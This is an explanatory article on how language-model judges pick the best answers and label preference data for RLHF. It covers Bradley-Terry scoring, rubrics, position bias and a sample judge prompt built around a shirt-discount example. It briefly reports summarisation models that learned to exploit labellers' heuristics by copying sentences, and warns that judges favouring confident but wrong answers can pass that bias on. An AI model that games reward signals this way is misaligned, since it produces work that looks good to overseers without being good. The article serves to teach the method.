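# Using a language model to pick the best of several answers and to label preference data for RLHF

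## How a choice between answers becomes a training signal

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's comparisons of its answers. People read two or more answers to the same prompt and pick the one they prefer, and training then makes the model more likely to write answers like the preferred one. OpenAI trained ChatGPT this way, and Anthropic, Meta and Nvidia have used RLHF for their own models. Since 2022, developers have also used language models to compare answers. A model in this role, called the judge, takes the prompt, the candidate answers and criteria such as accuracy, conciseness and tone, and outputs a choice, a tie, or a probability that one answer is better. When a model's comparisons replace people's, the method is called reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF).

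Before RLHF and other later training, a language model has only learned to continue text. Lambert (2026) shows the difference in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* with an unfinished sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. Llama 3.1 405B Base, which had only been through its first training, gave George W. Bush's name and then continued with governors, executive orders and calendar trivia. Tülu 3 405B, which had been through RLHF and other later training, named him, gave his dates in office and stopped.

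An invented example will serve from here on. A user types: "An $80 shirt is 25% off, then 10% tax is added. What do I pay?" The discount brings the price down to $60 and the tax adds $6, so the answer is $66. Suppose a model has produced four answers:

- **A** is correct, short and friendly.
- **B** is correct but five paragraphs long.
- **C** is warm, confident and wrong. It gives $68, from netting the two percentages into a single 15% discount.
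- **D** is the bare "66."

Most people would probably rank A first, but they would agree less about the rest. A shopper at the till might like D, and a pupil who wants to see the working might prefer B.

### Sampling, comparing, training

RLHF usually starts with a model that developers have already fine-tuned on example answers so that it can follow instructions. The training then has three steps.

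First, the model being trained, called the policy, samples several candidate answers to each prompt. A language model normally chooses each next word partly at random, so the same prompt can produce different answers on different attempts.

Next, a person or a judge compares two of the candidates, say A and C, and prefers A. The developers store the prompt with A labeled "chosen" and C labeled "rejected", which together form a preference pair. A full ranking of the four shirt answers yields six such pairs.

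The last step is to train the policy to produce the kind of answers favoured in the comparisons. In the classic method, developers first train a reward model, a second network that takes a prompt and one answer and returns a single score. They fit it to the preference pairs so that chosen answers score higher than rejected ones. The policy then generates answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning adjusts the policy towards higher scores. A later method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), trains the policy on the pairs without a separate reward model. Developers can repeat the process with new comparisons of the improved policy's answers.

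Training a reward model lets a limited number of judgements guide training on many more answers. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) report how much data they used for InstructGPT, OpenAI's forerunner of ChatGPT. The first fine-tuning used about 13,000 prompts with example answers, and the reward model learned from rankings of answers to 33,000 prompts. Reinforcement learning then used 31,000 prompts with no human labels, because the reward model scored every answer.

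### Why compare instead of writing a formula

Reinforcement learning needs a number for each answer, and it is hard to write a rule that scores answers well. For the shirt question, giving one point for containing the number 66 leaves A, B and D tied. Subtracting points for every word then puts D first. Adding a bonus for friendly phrases raises A's score, but it also raises C's, and a policy trained on this rule could keep earning the bonus by gushing.

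Summarisation researchers had such a formula for years. ROUGE counts the overlap in wording between a summary and a reference summary written by a person. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) compared ROUGE with a reward model trained on human comparisons. The reward model predicted people's preferences better, and people judged summaries optimised for it to be better than summaries optimised for ROUGE.

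People can often recognise what they want without being able to specify or produce it. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues wanted a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips. A formula that rewards backflips is hard to devise, and hardly anyone could steer the joints through one by hand, but anyone can watch two clips and say which looks more like a backflip. Lambert's textbook chapter *Preference Data* extends the point to text, where both people and models find it far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one. The whole case for using a model as a judge depends on this, but it holds better for some qualities than for others. Anyone can see at a glance that B is long, but to see that C is wrong, a reader has to do the sum, which makes comparing about as much work as answering.

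Developers could also ask for a score out of ten, but Christiano and colleagues found that people gave consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent absolute scores. Lambert describes training on relative rankings as common practice. Some annotation forms do ask how strongly the reader prefers one answer, on a five- or eight-point scale, but developers have often reduced this rating to a win or loss before training the reward model. "A over B" and "A over C" then get the same label, even though B is merely long and C is wrong.

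Lambert stresses that the label "chosen" means an answer was better than the alternatives shown, not necessarily that it is correct. B is correct, but it is labeled "rejected" whenever it is compared with A. It is a bigger problem when a wrong answer is labeled "chosen". Suppose the policy had produced only C and a fifth answer of $88, which adds the tax but forgets the discount. A sensible judge would choose C. The policy can still learn from that pair that the discount matters, but the record doesn't show that C's answer of $68 is wrong.

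For arithmetic, developers can avoid part of this problem by having a program check the final number, and they do build pairs automatically by matching a correct answer with an incorrect one. C fails this check and A, B and D pass, but the order among those three is still a matter of preference.

### From wins and losses to scores

The reward model has to turn a pile of wins and losses into scores. Nearly all of this work uses a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. The Bradley-Terry model gives every answer a score and ties the chance of winning to the difference between two scores:

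P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(score A − score B)))

If A scores 1.2 and B scores 0.2, the difference is 1, and the chance that A wins is 1/(1 + exp(−1)), or about 0.73. Equal scores give 0.5, and a difference of 3 gives 0.95. In chess, the difference between two players' Elo ratings predicts the result of a game in much the same way.

In training, the choices are known and the scores are not, so the fitting procedure looks for scores that make the recorded choices as probable as possible under the formula. If 73 people in 100 preferred A to B, the best-fitting difference between their scores is about 1. Training fits a reward model to choices across thousands of prompts at once, and because the model computes the score from the text, it can also score answers that nobody has compared. In the simplest version, the score is a weighted sum of features of the text. *Reinforcement Learning from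 Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, shows that fitting this version is ordinary logistic regression, the standard statistical tool for yes-or-no outcomes, on the difference between two answers' features.

The formula uses only the difference between two scores, so scores of 101.2 and 100.2 would give the same 0.73. Comparisons alone therefore cannot fix where zero lies, and a score of 1.2 on its own does not mean that an answer is good or even correct. Liu and colleagues advise interpreting a reward model only by how it ranks answers. Developers choose a zero by convention. Stiennon and colleagues, for example, shifted the scores so that the human-written reference summaries averaged 0.

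The formula also assumes that one number per answer can account for people's choices. A theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in 1947 justifies using such a number by showing that a person whose preferences obey certain axioms behaves as if maximising a single utility. *Lecture 8*, teaching material on the website of Lambert's book, says that essentially none of those conditions hold in RLHF. Preferences drift while people are labelling, depend on context and framing, have several dimensions, and can be circular. A reader of the shirt answers could easily prefer A to B because A is shorter, B to D because B shows the working, and D to A because D skips the pleasantries. No three scores can reproduce those preferences, so the fitted reward model's scores will be a compromise.

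Annotators also make mistakes, and a tired one can click the wrong button however large the gap in scores. Under the plain formula, though, the better answer's chance of being chosen approaches 100% as the gap grows. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that 10% of responses were random, which caps the predicted chance at 95%.

### Returning the winner or storing the comparison

Suppose a judge reads the four shirt answers and picks A. The developer can do two things with that choice.

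One use of the choice is to send A to the user and discard the other answers. This is best-of-n, which generates n candidates and keeps the highest-ranked one. It doesn't change the policy, so if another user asks the same question, the policy may write C again, and the system has to generate and judge several candidates again.

The other is to store the comparison and train on it later. This may not help the person who asked, but it affects later answers, including those to questions about discounts on shoes. The judge only has to pick the best answer for best-of-n, but when the model trains on a preference pair, what it learns also depends on which answer was rejected. Pairing A with C mostly teaches it to get the sum right, while pairing A with B teaches it about length.

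The judge's mistakes also have different effects in the two uses. Suppose the judge picks C over A because C is warmer. If C is returned to the user, it misleads one shopper by two dollars. In a training set of tens of thousands of pairs, one such error hardly matters. But if the judge consistently favors warm and confident answers, the reward model will learn that bias too, because nothing in the data distinguishes it from any other preference.

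The two uses can overlap. In rejection sampling, which Lambert calls the most basic RLHF technique, developers keep only the highest-scoring candidates and fine-tune the policy on them as if they were example answers. With image generators such as Midjourney, the user picks one of several pictures, and the company, by Lambert's account, also trains on that choice.

### From video clips to model judges

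Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind developed the method on simulated robots and video games. They showed people pairs of clips one to two seconds long, and contractors took three to five seconds to compare a typical pair. With 700 comparisons, the agent came close to the performance of ordinary reinforcement learning with access to the true reward on a set of simulated robotics tasks. The backflip took 900 comparisons and less than an hour of the researchers' own time. When they collected all the comparisons at the start of training instead of throughout, the reward model captured only part of the goal. An agent playing Pong, for example, sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to endless rallies.

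Two years later, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI applied the idea to text in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019). They needed only 5,000 comparisons to change the style of a model's writing. The method worked less well for summaries. Models trained on 60,000 comparisons mostly copied whole sentences from the source text, yet the labellers rated the results highly. The researchers suspected that the labellers were relying on simple heuristics and that the models had learned to exploit them.

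Stiennon and colleagues responded by working much more closely with their labellers and collected 64,832 comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts. People preferred the summaries from their 1.3-billion-parameter model to the posters' own 61% of the time. For a model ten times larger that had not been trained on comparisons, the figure was 43%. Length explained part of the preference, since the models had learned to write longer summaries, and correcting for it lowered the preference for them by about 5%.

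For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues extended the task from summaries to whatever prompts customers typed. Their team of about 40 contractors ranked four to nine answers at a time. This is efficient because K answers give K(K−1)/2 pairs, so four answers yield 6 pairs and nine yield 36. But pairs from one ranking overlap heavily, and the reward model overfitted when the researchers shuffled all the pairs together, so they kept each prompt's pairs in a single training batch. People preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of GPT-3, which is more than 100 times its size.

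The contractors agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, so on roughly a quarter of comparisons the label depended on which contractor gave it. Ouyang and colleagues said the model had learned the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their labellers and researchers, and did not claim to have captured human values in general.

Human comparisons are expensive, which explains much of the interest in model judges. Lambert considers a contract of around $500,000 small. In *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), a model supplied the harmlessness labels by choosing between answers according to written principles, while people supplied the helpfulness labels. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2023) reported that training on model-made labels performed comparably to training on human ones for summaries and two kinds of dialogue. Many teams new to RLHF now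 skip human data altogether, according to Lambert, though the exact mix of human and model labels behind the latest models is not public.

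## Choosing the judge and writing its instructions

The quality of a model-made label depends on the judge model and its prompt. Lee and colleagues measured both effects on summaries of Reddit posts. The judge's agreement with people ranged from 62.7% to 78.0% when only the model's size changed, and from 69.8% to 78.0% when only the prompt changed.

### Which model judges

Lee and colleagues used three sizes of Google's PaLM 2 as judges. The large one agreed with people on 78.0% of comparisons, the small one on 73.8% and the extra-small one on 62.7%, where guessing would give 50%. A large judge costs more per call, but in the classic method it labels each pair only once, before reinforcement learning begins. Lee and colleagues estimated that model labels were more than ten times cheaper than human ones. Lambert's newer estimate, in *Lecture 7*, is $1 to $10 or more for a human preference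 label and under a cent for one from a model such as GPT-4o.

Small general models still make poor judges. In *Small Reward Models via Backward Inference*, Wang, Brahman and colleagues (2026) had 13 open models with at most 8 billion parameters pick the best of four answers. The models averaged between 17% and 21% correct, depending on how the prompt posed the question, while guessing would score 25%. One model scored 1.7%, presumably because it often failed to name a winner. The researchers capped the output at 512 tokens (words or pieces of words), which leaves little room for reasoning.

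They raised the same models' accuracy to 34.5% by having the model read only the answer and guess the prompt behind it. The answer's score is the overlap in wording between the guess and the real prompt. This method catches off-topic answers, but it would hardly separate A from C in the shirt example, because both suggest the same question. On mathematics its accuracy was 27.2%, barely better than chance.

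A fairly small judge can do well if the question is narrow. In *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026), GPT-OSS-20B checked whether answers met single criteria and agreed with the human annotators, two of the paper's authors, on 89.3% of 664 items. Overall preferences are harder to judge, even for large models. *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025) compared judges with the majority of three experts on 100 samples. GPT-5-Thinking agreed with the majority 75.3% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Pro 73.9%, but their scores on Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, were further apart, at 0.44 and 0.27.

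Using several judges doesn't necessarily help. In the co-scientist study, a majority vote of three judges agreed with the experts 69.2% of the time, less often than either of those two judges alone. But *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) cites a study in which a panel of small judges from different model families matched human raters more closely than one large judge did.

### Models trained to judge

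Some developers have fine-tuned models specifically for judging, such as Prometheus and its successor Prometheus 2, both open models from 2024. Lambert finds little use of such judges in documented training recipes. He argues that frontier models have already been trained so much in judging that a team rarely needs its own judge, unless its task depends on private data. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) tested the 7-billion-parameter Prometheus 2 on RewardBench, a collection of answer pairs with known preferences. Prometheus 2 reached 75.2% at best, while Llama 3.1 8B, a general model of about the same size, reached 79.3% and GPT-4o reached 90.5%.

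In 2025 researchers began to train judges by reinforcement learning. Each training example contains a prompt, two answers and a gold label, which records the verdict that the developers treat as correct. The judge writes out its reasoning and then a verdict, and it earns a reward R:

R = 1 if the verdict matches the gold label, and 0 otherwise

Training makes the reasoning that led to rewarded verdicts more likely, so nobody has to write examples of good reasoning.

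Getting gold labels is the hard part. In *J1*, Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025) made 22,000 pairs without human labels. For 5,000 mathematics problems, the rejected answer did not match the known result. For 17,000 prompts from real users, a model distorted the instruction and answered the distorted version, which gave a poor answer to the original. *JURIST* (2026), a judge for computer code, gets its labels by running the candidate programs against tests. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) instead uses the verdicts of a larger model, gpt-oss-120b, as gold labels, so its judges learn that model's preferences rather than people's.

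The 70-billion-parameter J1 judge improved much more at spotting incorrect answers than at predicting what people like. Training raised its accuracy from 65.7% to 72.9% on pairs with a checkable answer, but only from 65.9% to 66.3% on pairs that people had labelled by preference. The 8-billion-parameter version gained about four points on each. DeepSeek-R1, a general reasoning model almost ten times the size of the larger judge, beat it on both, with 76.5% and 68.0%, which fits Lambert's advice.

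Hong, Yu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback via Position-Selective Self-Distillation* that a verdict depends on which criteria the judge chooses and how carefully it applies them. For a sum, correctness is the obvious criterion, so the verdict depends on how carefully the judge checks the answers. For a story, the choice of criteria can decide the verdict, and rewarding the judge for its final verdict doesn't directly teach it which criteria to choose. In one of their examples, the judge chose originality, while the human annotator had cared about whether the details were verifiable.

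One way to train a judge uses the one- or two-sentence reasons that annotators gave for their choices. A copy of the judge reads the annotator's reason, and the judge learns to match the copy's word-by-word predictions without seeing that reason. This method beat training on verdicts alone by 2 to 9 percentage points on subjective categories and stayed competitive on objective ones.

### One answer, two answers or the whole list

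A pointwise judge reads one answer and gives it a score, perhaps from 1 to 10. A pairwise judge reads two and picks the better one. A listwise judge reads all the candidates and ranks them. For the four shirt answers, pointwise judging takes four calls, pairwise judging takes six and listwise judging takes one. With 16 candidates, they take 16, 120 and 1. Pairwise judging takes twice as many calls if the judge sees each pair in both orders, a common precaution against favouring whichever answer comes first.

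Pointwise scores often tie, and if two answers both get a 9, there is no winner. But the order of the answers can't affect a pointwise judge, because it sees each answer separately. Whitehouse and colleagues trained pointwise and pairwise judges on the same pairs. On the checkable pairs, the small pointwise judge gave equal scores in 9.4% of cases, while the small pairwise judge changed its verdict in 36.8% of cases when the answers switched places.

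The pointwise judge was also more accurate, 53.8% against 39.1%, but the pairwise judge faced a stricter test because it had to be right in both orders to get credit. In a single order it was right about 59% of the time.

The best form also depends on the model. Wang, Zhang and Choi found that GPT-4o did better on RewardBench when it compared answers (90.5%) than when it scored them separately (88.0%), while smaller models often did better with separate scores. They suggest that only a strong judge can make good use of seeing both answers. A mixed form, in which the judge reads both answers but scores each, helped small models that struggled to name a winner outright. For the very small judges that Wang, Brahman and colleagues tested, listwise ranking was the best of the three forms by a small margin, but it showed strong position bias.

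Pairwise judging works well for comparing a few candidates of similar quality, and it produces preference pairs directly. Pointwise judging is more practical when there are many candidates, or when the developer wants to reject every answer that scores below some threshold. A listwise call takes little compute as a first screening of a handful of short answers, but the prompt grows with every candidate.

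### Defining the criteria and weighing them

A judge that looks for "conciseness" could put D above A because D is shorter, or A above D because D leaves out the working. Two human readers could disagree in the same way. It helps to say what each score looks like. For the shirt question, the instructions might use a scale from 1 to 5, with even numbers for cases in between:

- Accuracy: 5 if the amount and every step are right, 3 if the amount is right but a step is wrong, 1 if the amount is wrong.
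- Conciseness: 5 if the answer gives the amount and just enough working to check it, 3 if it omits the working or adds a few needless sentences, 1 if most of it is needless.
- Tone: 5 if the wording is friendly and plain, 3 if it is neutral, 1 if it is curt or condescending.

These invented scores show how much the result then depends on the weights. The last column weights accuracy at 60% and the other two criteria at 20% each.

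| Answer | Accuracy | Conciseness | Tone | Equal weights | 60/20/20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| B | 5 | 1 | 4 | 3.3 | 4.0 |
| C | 1 | 5 | 5 | 3.7 | 2.6 |
| D | 5 | 3 | 1 | 3.0 | 3.8 |

A wins whatever the weights. If the policy had produced only the other three answers, equal weights would make C the winner, even though it is the only wrong answer. With 60% of the weight on accuracy, B would win. If the other two criteria share the remaining weight equally, accuracy needs more than about 38% of the total to stop C from winning. D would win under a strict order, in which conciseness counts only between answers that tie on accuracy.

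Ranking the criteria in strict order, with accuracy first, keeps a pleasant style from making up for an arithmetic error, but it also lets a one-point difference in accuracy override everything else. Using accuracy as a pass-or-fail check and then weighing the remaining criteria avoids this problem. Neither method helps much with a task like writing a birthday poem, where the candidates seldom differ in accuracy.

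The simplest option is to ask the judge for one overall verdict. The pairwise prompt in *PReMISE* (2026) lists several dimensions, states that some may not apply, and leaves the judge to weigh the rest. This takes one model call and works for tasks as different as poetry and arithmetic, but the developer can't see how much each dimension counted, and the weighting may change from one prompt to the next.

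*Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement* (Huynh, Shelby and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a judge agrees more with people when it scores each criterion separately. It measured agreement on school essays with Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two raters put everything in the same order and 0 when their orders are unrelated. When GPT-4o rated the ideas in one set of essays, tau was 0.46 with all the criteria in one call and 0.47 with a separate call for each. Adding background and three example essays (good, middling and poor) raised tau to 0.55. With the same changes, tau for Llama 3.1 70B stayed at about 0.55.

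Scores on separate criteria still have to be combined into one verdict. Huynh and colleagues counted an essay as better only if it was at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one, and they report that such cautious rules tended to lower agreement with people. Under their rule, neither B nor D wins, because B has the better tone and D is more concise.

### Rubrics and reference answers

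Accuracy, conciseness and tone are general principles that apply to almost any prompt. A rubric is a written list of criteria, often made for a single prompt, and it can be much more specific. One for the shirt question might ask:

- Is the final amount $66?
- Does the answer avoid merging the two percentages into a 15% discount?
- Does it show enough working for the reader to check the amount?
- Does it take three sentences or fewer?

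Each item should test one thing, and it shouldn't fail answers that are right. The item "Does the answer take off the discount before adding tax?" would fail a correct answer that adds the tax first. Adding the tax first gives $88, and 25% off that is $66, the same total as taking off the discount first.

Lambert describes rubrics that separate hard rules, which an answer must satisfy, from softer principles such as engaging language. Other rubrics give each item a weight. He reproduces one set of instructions for a model to write 7 to 20 items, with weights of up to 5 for essential facts and negative weights for common mistakes. Merging the percentages would be one of those mistakes.

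A judge can check all the items in one call or each item in a separate call, which would take 16 calls for the four items above and four answers. The single-item prompt in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) tells the judge to accept an item with several parts only if the answer meets every part. Developers have to decide how to score partly met items. The judges in the co-scientist study were stricter than the experts, probably because the judges and experts treated such items differently.

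People still seem to write better rubrics than models do. *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,147 difficult pairs of answers. Experts wrote a rubric for each prompt without seeing the answers, usually with four to six yes-or-no items. Ordinary judges picked the better answer 40% to 47% of the time, and judges that wrote and applied their own rubrics did so about 58% of the time. Accuracy was 27% higher with human-written rubrics than with model-written ones, and extra computation didn't close the gap. The models could check explicit instructions but often missed unstated requirements, such as rest breaks in a walking tour for elderly people.

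The low scores partly reflect how Zhang and colleagues chose the pairs. They looked for pairs in which the worse answer was longer, better formatted or more confident, which is why a judge can score below the 50% expected from guessing. The benchmark shows that rubrics help with misleading pairs like A and C, but it doesn't show how much they help with ordinary ones.

Developers often have models write rubrics because this costs far less than hiring experts. In the baseline method of *Support Vector Rubrics* (2026), a model sees only the prompt, not the answers, so it can't tailor the rubric to one of them. It works out what a strong answer needs and how answers are likely to fail, then writes four to seven checkable questions.

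Longer rubrics aren't necessarily better. *Rubricon* (2026) compares rubrics on four datasets, where the experts' lists averaged between 7 and 31 items and one automatic method produced almost 42. Huynh and colleagues found that more complex rubrics tended to lower agreement with people. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) reports that clarifying rubrics without human labels also failed to raise agreement with people, though it made judges agree more with one another.

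Prompt-specific rubrics can have only a small advantage over other instructions when the judge's output is used as a training reward. Huang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Bootstrapping Exploration with Group-Level Natural Language Feedback in Reinforcement Learning*, trained Llama 3.1 8B with three kinds of judge prompt. The average benchmark score was 35.8 with plain ratings from 1 to 10, 39.9 with comparisons against a reference answer and 40.1 with prompt-specific rubrics. GPT-4o graded all the benchmarks, so these scores are also a model's judgments.

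A reference answer is a known good answer for the judge to compare with the candidates. For the shirt question, adding "The correct amount is $66" to the prompt reduces the accuracy check to matching a number. This works well for arithmetic but less well for open requests, where a good candidate may look nothing like the reference. Whitehouse and colleagues noticed that the judges they trained learned to write their own reference answers before comparing the candidates. That helps only if the judge can solve the problem. A judge that combined the two percentages, as C did, would get $68 and prefer C.

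### Reasoning first, or reading the probabilities

The prompts of Lee and colleagues had an introduction, sometimes a few worked examples, then the text with its two summaries, and an ending such as "Preferred Response=". They didn't wait for the judge to write a sentence. They read the probabilities it gave to "1" and "2" as the next token, and rescaled them to add up to one:

P(answer 1 is better) = p("1") / (p("1") + p("2"))

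If the judge gives "1" a probability of 0.54 and "2" a probability of 0.36, the result is 0.54 / (0.54 + 0.36) = 0.6. Unlike a bare "1", this number shows how close the call was, and a reward model can train on it directly. The same verdict can begin with more than one token, so *Auditing the Judge* (2026) adds up the probabilities of every token that expresses it. A commercial service may not provide all of these probabilities. The one used in that paper returned only those of the 20 most likely tokens.

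Lee and colleagues added reasoning by asking the judge to explain which summary was better, then putting its explanation into the prompt and reading the two probabilities. They tried this with a plain introduction that essentially asked which answer was better, and with a detailed one like the guidelines human annotators receive. The figures measure the large judge's agreement with people.

| Prompt | Summaries | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
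|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 76.1% | 67.8% | 69.4% |
| Plain, with reasoning | 77.5% | 69.1% | 70.6% |
| Plain, with two examples | 75.7% | 66.8% | 72.1% |
| Detailed | 77.4% | 67.6% | 70.1% |
| Detailed, with reasoning | 78.0% | 67.8% | 70.1% |
| Detailed, with eight examples | 69.8% | not tested | not tested |

Examples helped only with harmlessness, and eight of them made the judge clearly worse on summaries. Lee and colleagues suspected that the judge could already do the other tasks well and that the examples interfered. They also compared the 78.0% with an estimate that people agree with one another on 73% to 77% of such summary comparisons. This comparison favors the judge, because their summary test included only cases in which the human annotator was confident, which are presumably easier.

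Later experiments found that asking a judge to reason first can make it less accurate. Wang, Zhang and Choi had judges give scores and compared taking the single most likely score with averaging all the possible scores, weighted by their probabilities. Across this and other forms of judging, the average was more accurate in 92 of 120 cases, largely because the most likely score often produced ties. Asking for a brief explanation first made the averages less accurate in 30 of 40 cases. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, scored 79.3% on RewardBench without an explanation and 72.7% with one.

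Their explanation is that once a judge has argued for a verdict in writing, nearly all the probability goes to that verdict, which removes the uncertainty that made the average informative. But small judges that had to name a winner outright did need to reason. Without reasoning, Prometheus 2 fell from 75.4% to 33.4% on another benchmark.

Those judges were general models or had learned to judge from examples. Lambert describes a shift from reading the probabilities of "A" and "B" to having the judge reason before choosing, and reinforcement learning now trains that reasoning directly. This training has changed at least one older finding. Lee and colleagues found that averaging over several sampled explanations lowered agreement with people, while Whitehouse and colleagues gained up to 1.5 points by sampling 32 lines of reasoning and taking the most common verdict. The share of votes also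 recovers a rough probability, so if 24 of the 32 favour answer 1, the estimate is 0.75. But this takes 32 calls instead of one.

Reasoning first is clearly better for the shirt question, because the judge has to do the sum. Using the token probabilities may take less compute and be more informative when the choice is between two friendly greetings.

### A judge prompt for the shirt question

This prompt compares A and C. It uses a strict order of criteria and asks for reasoning before the verdict.

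```
Compare two answers to a shopper's question.

Question: An $80 shirt is 25% off, then 10% tax is added.
What do I pay?

Answer 1: You'll pay $66. The discount brings the shirt down
to $60, and the tax adds $6. Enjoy it!

Answer 2: Great news! 25% off and 10% tax come to 15% off,
so you'll pay exactly $68. Happy shopping!

Work out the correct amount yourself first. Then apply these
criteria in order, moving on only if the answers tie.

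1. Accuracy. An answer fails if its amount or any step is wrong.
2. Conciseness. Prefer the amount plus just enough working to
   check it. Missing working and needless sentences both count
   against an answer.
3. Tone. Prefer friendly, plain wording. Give no credit for
   sounding confident.

If both answers fail on accuracy, the verdict is "neither".

Reason in at most 150 words. Then finish with one line:
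Verdict: 1, 2, tie or neither
```

The "neither" option matters when the pair will become training data, because it lets the developer drop pairs in which both answers are wrong, such as C and the $88 answer.

To read token probabilities instead, the developer would remove the request for reasoning and the last two options, and end the prompt with "Better answer:". They would also want to check what the judge outputs at that point. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), a judge gave scores from 0 to 100, but its first token was almost always a single digit. Reading only that token would have turned a score of 85 into an 8 without raising an error. The researchers made the judge produce its scores in a fixed format, and accepted that it tended to give round numbers.

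The word limit in the prompt helps the judge reach a verdict before its output is cut off. The judge in *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) scored 88.3 on JudgeBench, a test of difficult answer pairs, but 83.7 when its output was capped at 4,096 tokens, because some outputs ended before the verdict.

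## From single verdicts to a ranking

The prompt for A and C lists A first and produces one verdict. To rank all four shirt answers, a developer has to collect and combine several verdicts.

### Asking in both orders

To offset position bias, developers often ask the judge about each pair twice, with the answers swapped, and average the results. Suppose the judge gives A a 0.8 probability of being better than B when A comes first and 0.6 when A comes second. The average is 0.7. If coming first adds 0.1 to either answer's probability, averaging removes the bias.

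A judge's probability often refers to the answer listed first, so the developer has to turn the second result round before averaging. Qian, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Who can we trust?*, use this formula:

P(A beats B) = ½ × [P(A wins when A is first) + 1 − P(B wins when B is first)]

In the example, this is ½ × (0.8 + 1 − 0.4) = 0.7.

Now suppose A gets 0.8 when it comes first and 0.3 when it comes second. The judge has picked whichever answer came first, so its two verdicts contradict each other. The average of 0.55 favors A only weakly. If the judge outputs only its choice, each answer has one win and the pair counts as a tie. For training data, the developer can drop the pair or have a person label it. Dropping these pairs removes unreliable labels but also many close calls, so the remaining pairs are easier than average.

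Averaging verdicts over both answer orders can't produce a useful ranking if the judge mostly chooses by position. In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025), GPT-3.5-Turbo compared three models' answers to the same prompts. Swapping the order changed at least one of the three verdicts on more than 96% of prompts. The averages were often close to 0.5, which leaves little basis for ranking the answers.

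### Every pair, a knockout or one list

These are the numbers of calls when the judge sees each pair in both orders:

| Scheme | 4 candidates | 16 candidates | Main loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every pair | 12 | 240 | Cost grows with the square of the number of candidates |
| Knockout | 6 | 30 | No reliable order below the winner |
| One list prompt | 1 | 1 | No margins and no check on position bias |

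Comparing every pair, as in a round-robin tournament, gives the most information. The next table shows invented averages for the shirt answers. Each row gives an answer's chance of beating each other answer, followed by its mean win rate.

| Answer | Against A | Against B | Against C | Against D | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| B | 0.30 | – | 0.45 | 0.65 | 0.47 |
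| C | 0.40 | 0.55 | – | 0.70 | 0.55 |
| D | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.30 | – | 0.28 |

C comes second, although it is the only wrong answer. This judge slightly prefers C to the long-winded B, and C easily beats D, the bare "66". The six verdicts all fit the order A, C, B, D, so no sensible way of combining them would put C last. To rank C last, the developer needs a better judge or a separate check of the sum.

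If a knockout pairs A with B and C with D, A and C win their matches and A beats C in the final. A also wins under the other two possible draws, because it beats every other answer. But if A meets C in the first round, B takes second place instead of C.

A single bad verdict in a knockout can also eliminate the best answer. If the judge's verdicts vary between attempts and the table gives each answer's chance of winning each match, A wins the knockout only 44% to 52% of the time, depending on the draw. If the judge compares every pair instead, A can lose once and still come first.

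A list prompt takes the fewest calls, but the list doesn't show that A's lead over C is narrow. A single list also can't contradict itself, so its consistency isn't evidence that the ranking is good. Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Can LLMs Rank?* that a method could shuffle the candidates at random, report comparisons that match the shuffled order, and look perfectly consistent. Repeating the list prompt with the candidates in different orders shows how much the ranking depends on position. Averaging the ranks from four such lists still takes only four calls.

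Another shortcut is to compare every candidate with one fixed opponent, which takes 6 calls for the shirt answers. Benchmarks that rank whole models often do this. Xu, Ruis and colleagues ranked 20 models 20 times, with a different one of the models as the opponent each time, and only 20% of the models kept the same place in all 20 rankings. Comparing every pair instead raised the rank correlation with a leaderboard of human votes from 95.0% to 96.4%.

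They also tried a tournament that needs fewer comparisons because it matches each new model with opponents near its estimated strength. Adding a sixteenth model to a leaderboard then takes 4 opponents instead of 15, and the results were almost as good as when they compared every pair. Developers could place a new candidate answer the same way, though errors matter more when the ranking covers one prompt instead of hundreds.

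### Fitting Bradley-Terry scores

The Bradley-Terry model turns the table into one score per answer. If all four scores start at 0, the formula predicts that each answer wins half its matches, or 1.5 out of 3. A actually has 0.70 + 0.60 + 0.80 = 2.10 wins, so its score has to rise, while D's has to fall because it has only 0.85. The fitting procedure repeats these adjustments until every predicted total matches the observed one.

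With the average set to 0, the fitted scores are 0.66 for A, 0.16 for C, −0.10 for B and −0.71 for D. They predict that A beats B 68% of the time, compared with 70% in the table. The other predictions are also within about 2 percentage points of the table's values.

The order is the same as with mean win rates, as it always is when the table covers every pair equally. Fitted scores are more useful when some pairs are missing. Suppose the judge compared only A with B, A with C, and C with D. B and D then both have a win rate of 0.30, but B lost to A, the strongest answer, while D lost to C, which had itself lost to A. The fitted scores therefore put B 0.41 above D.

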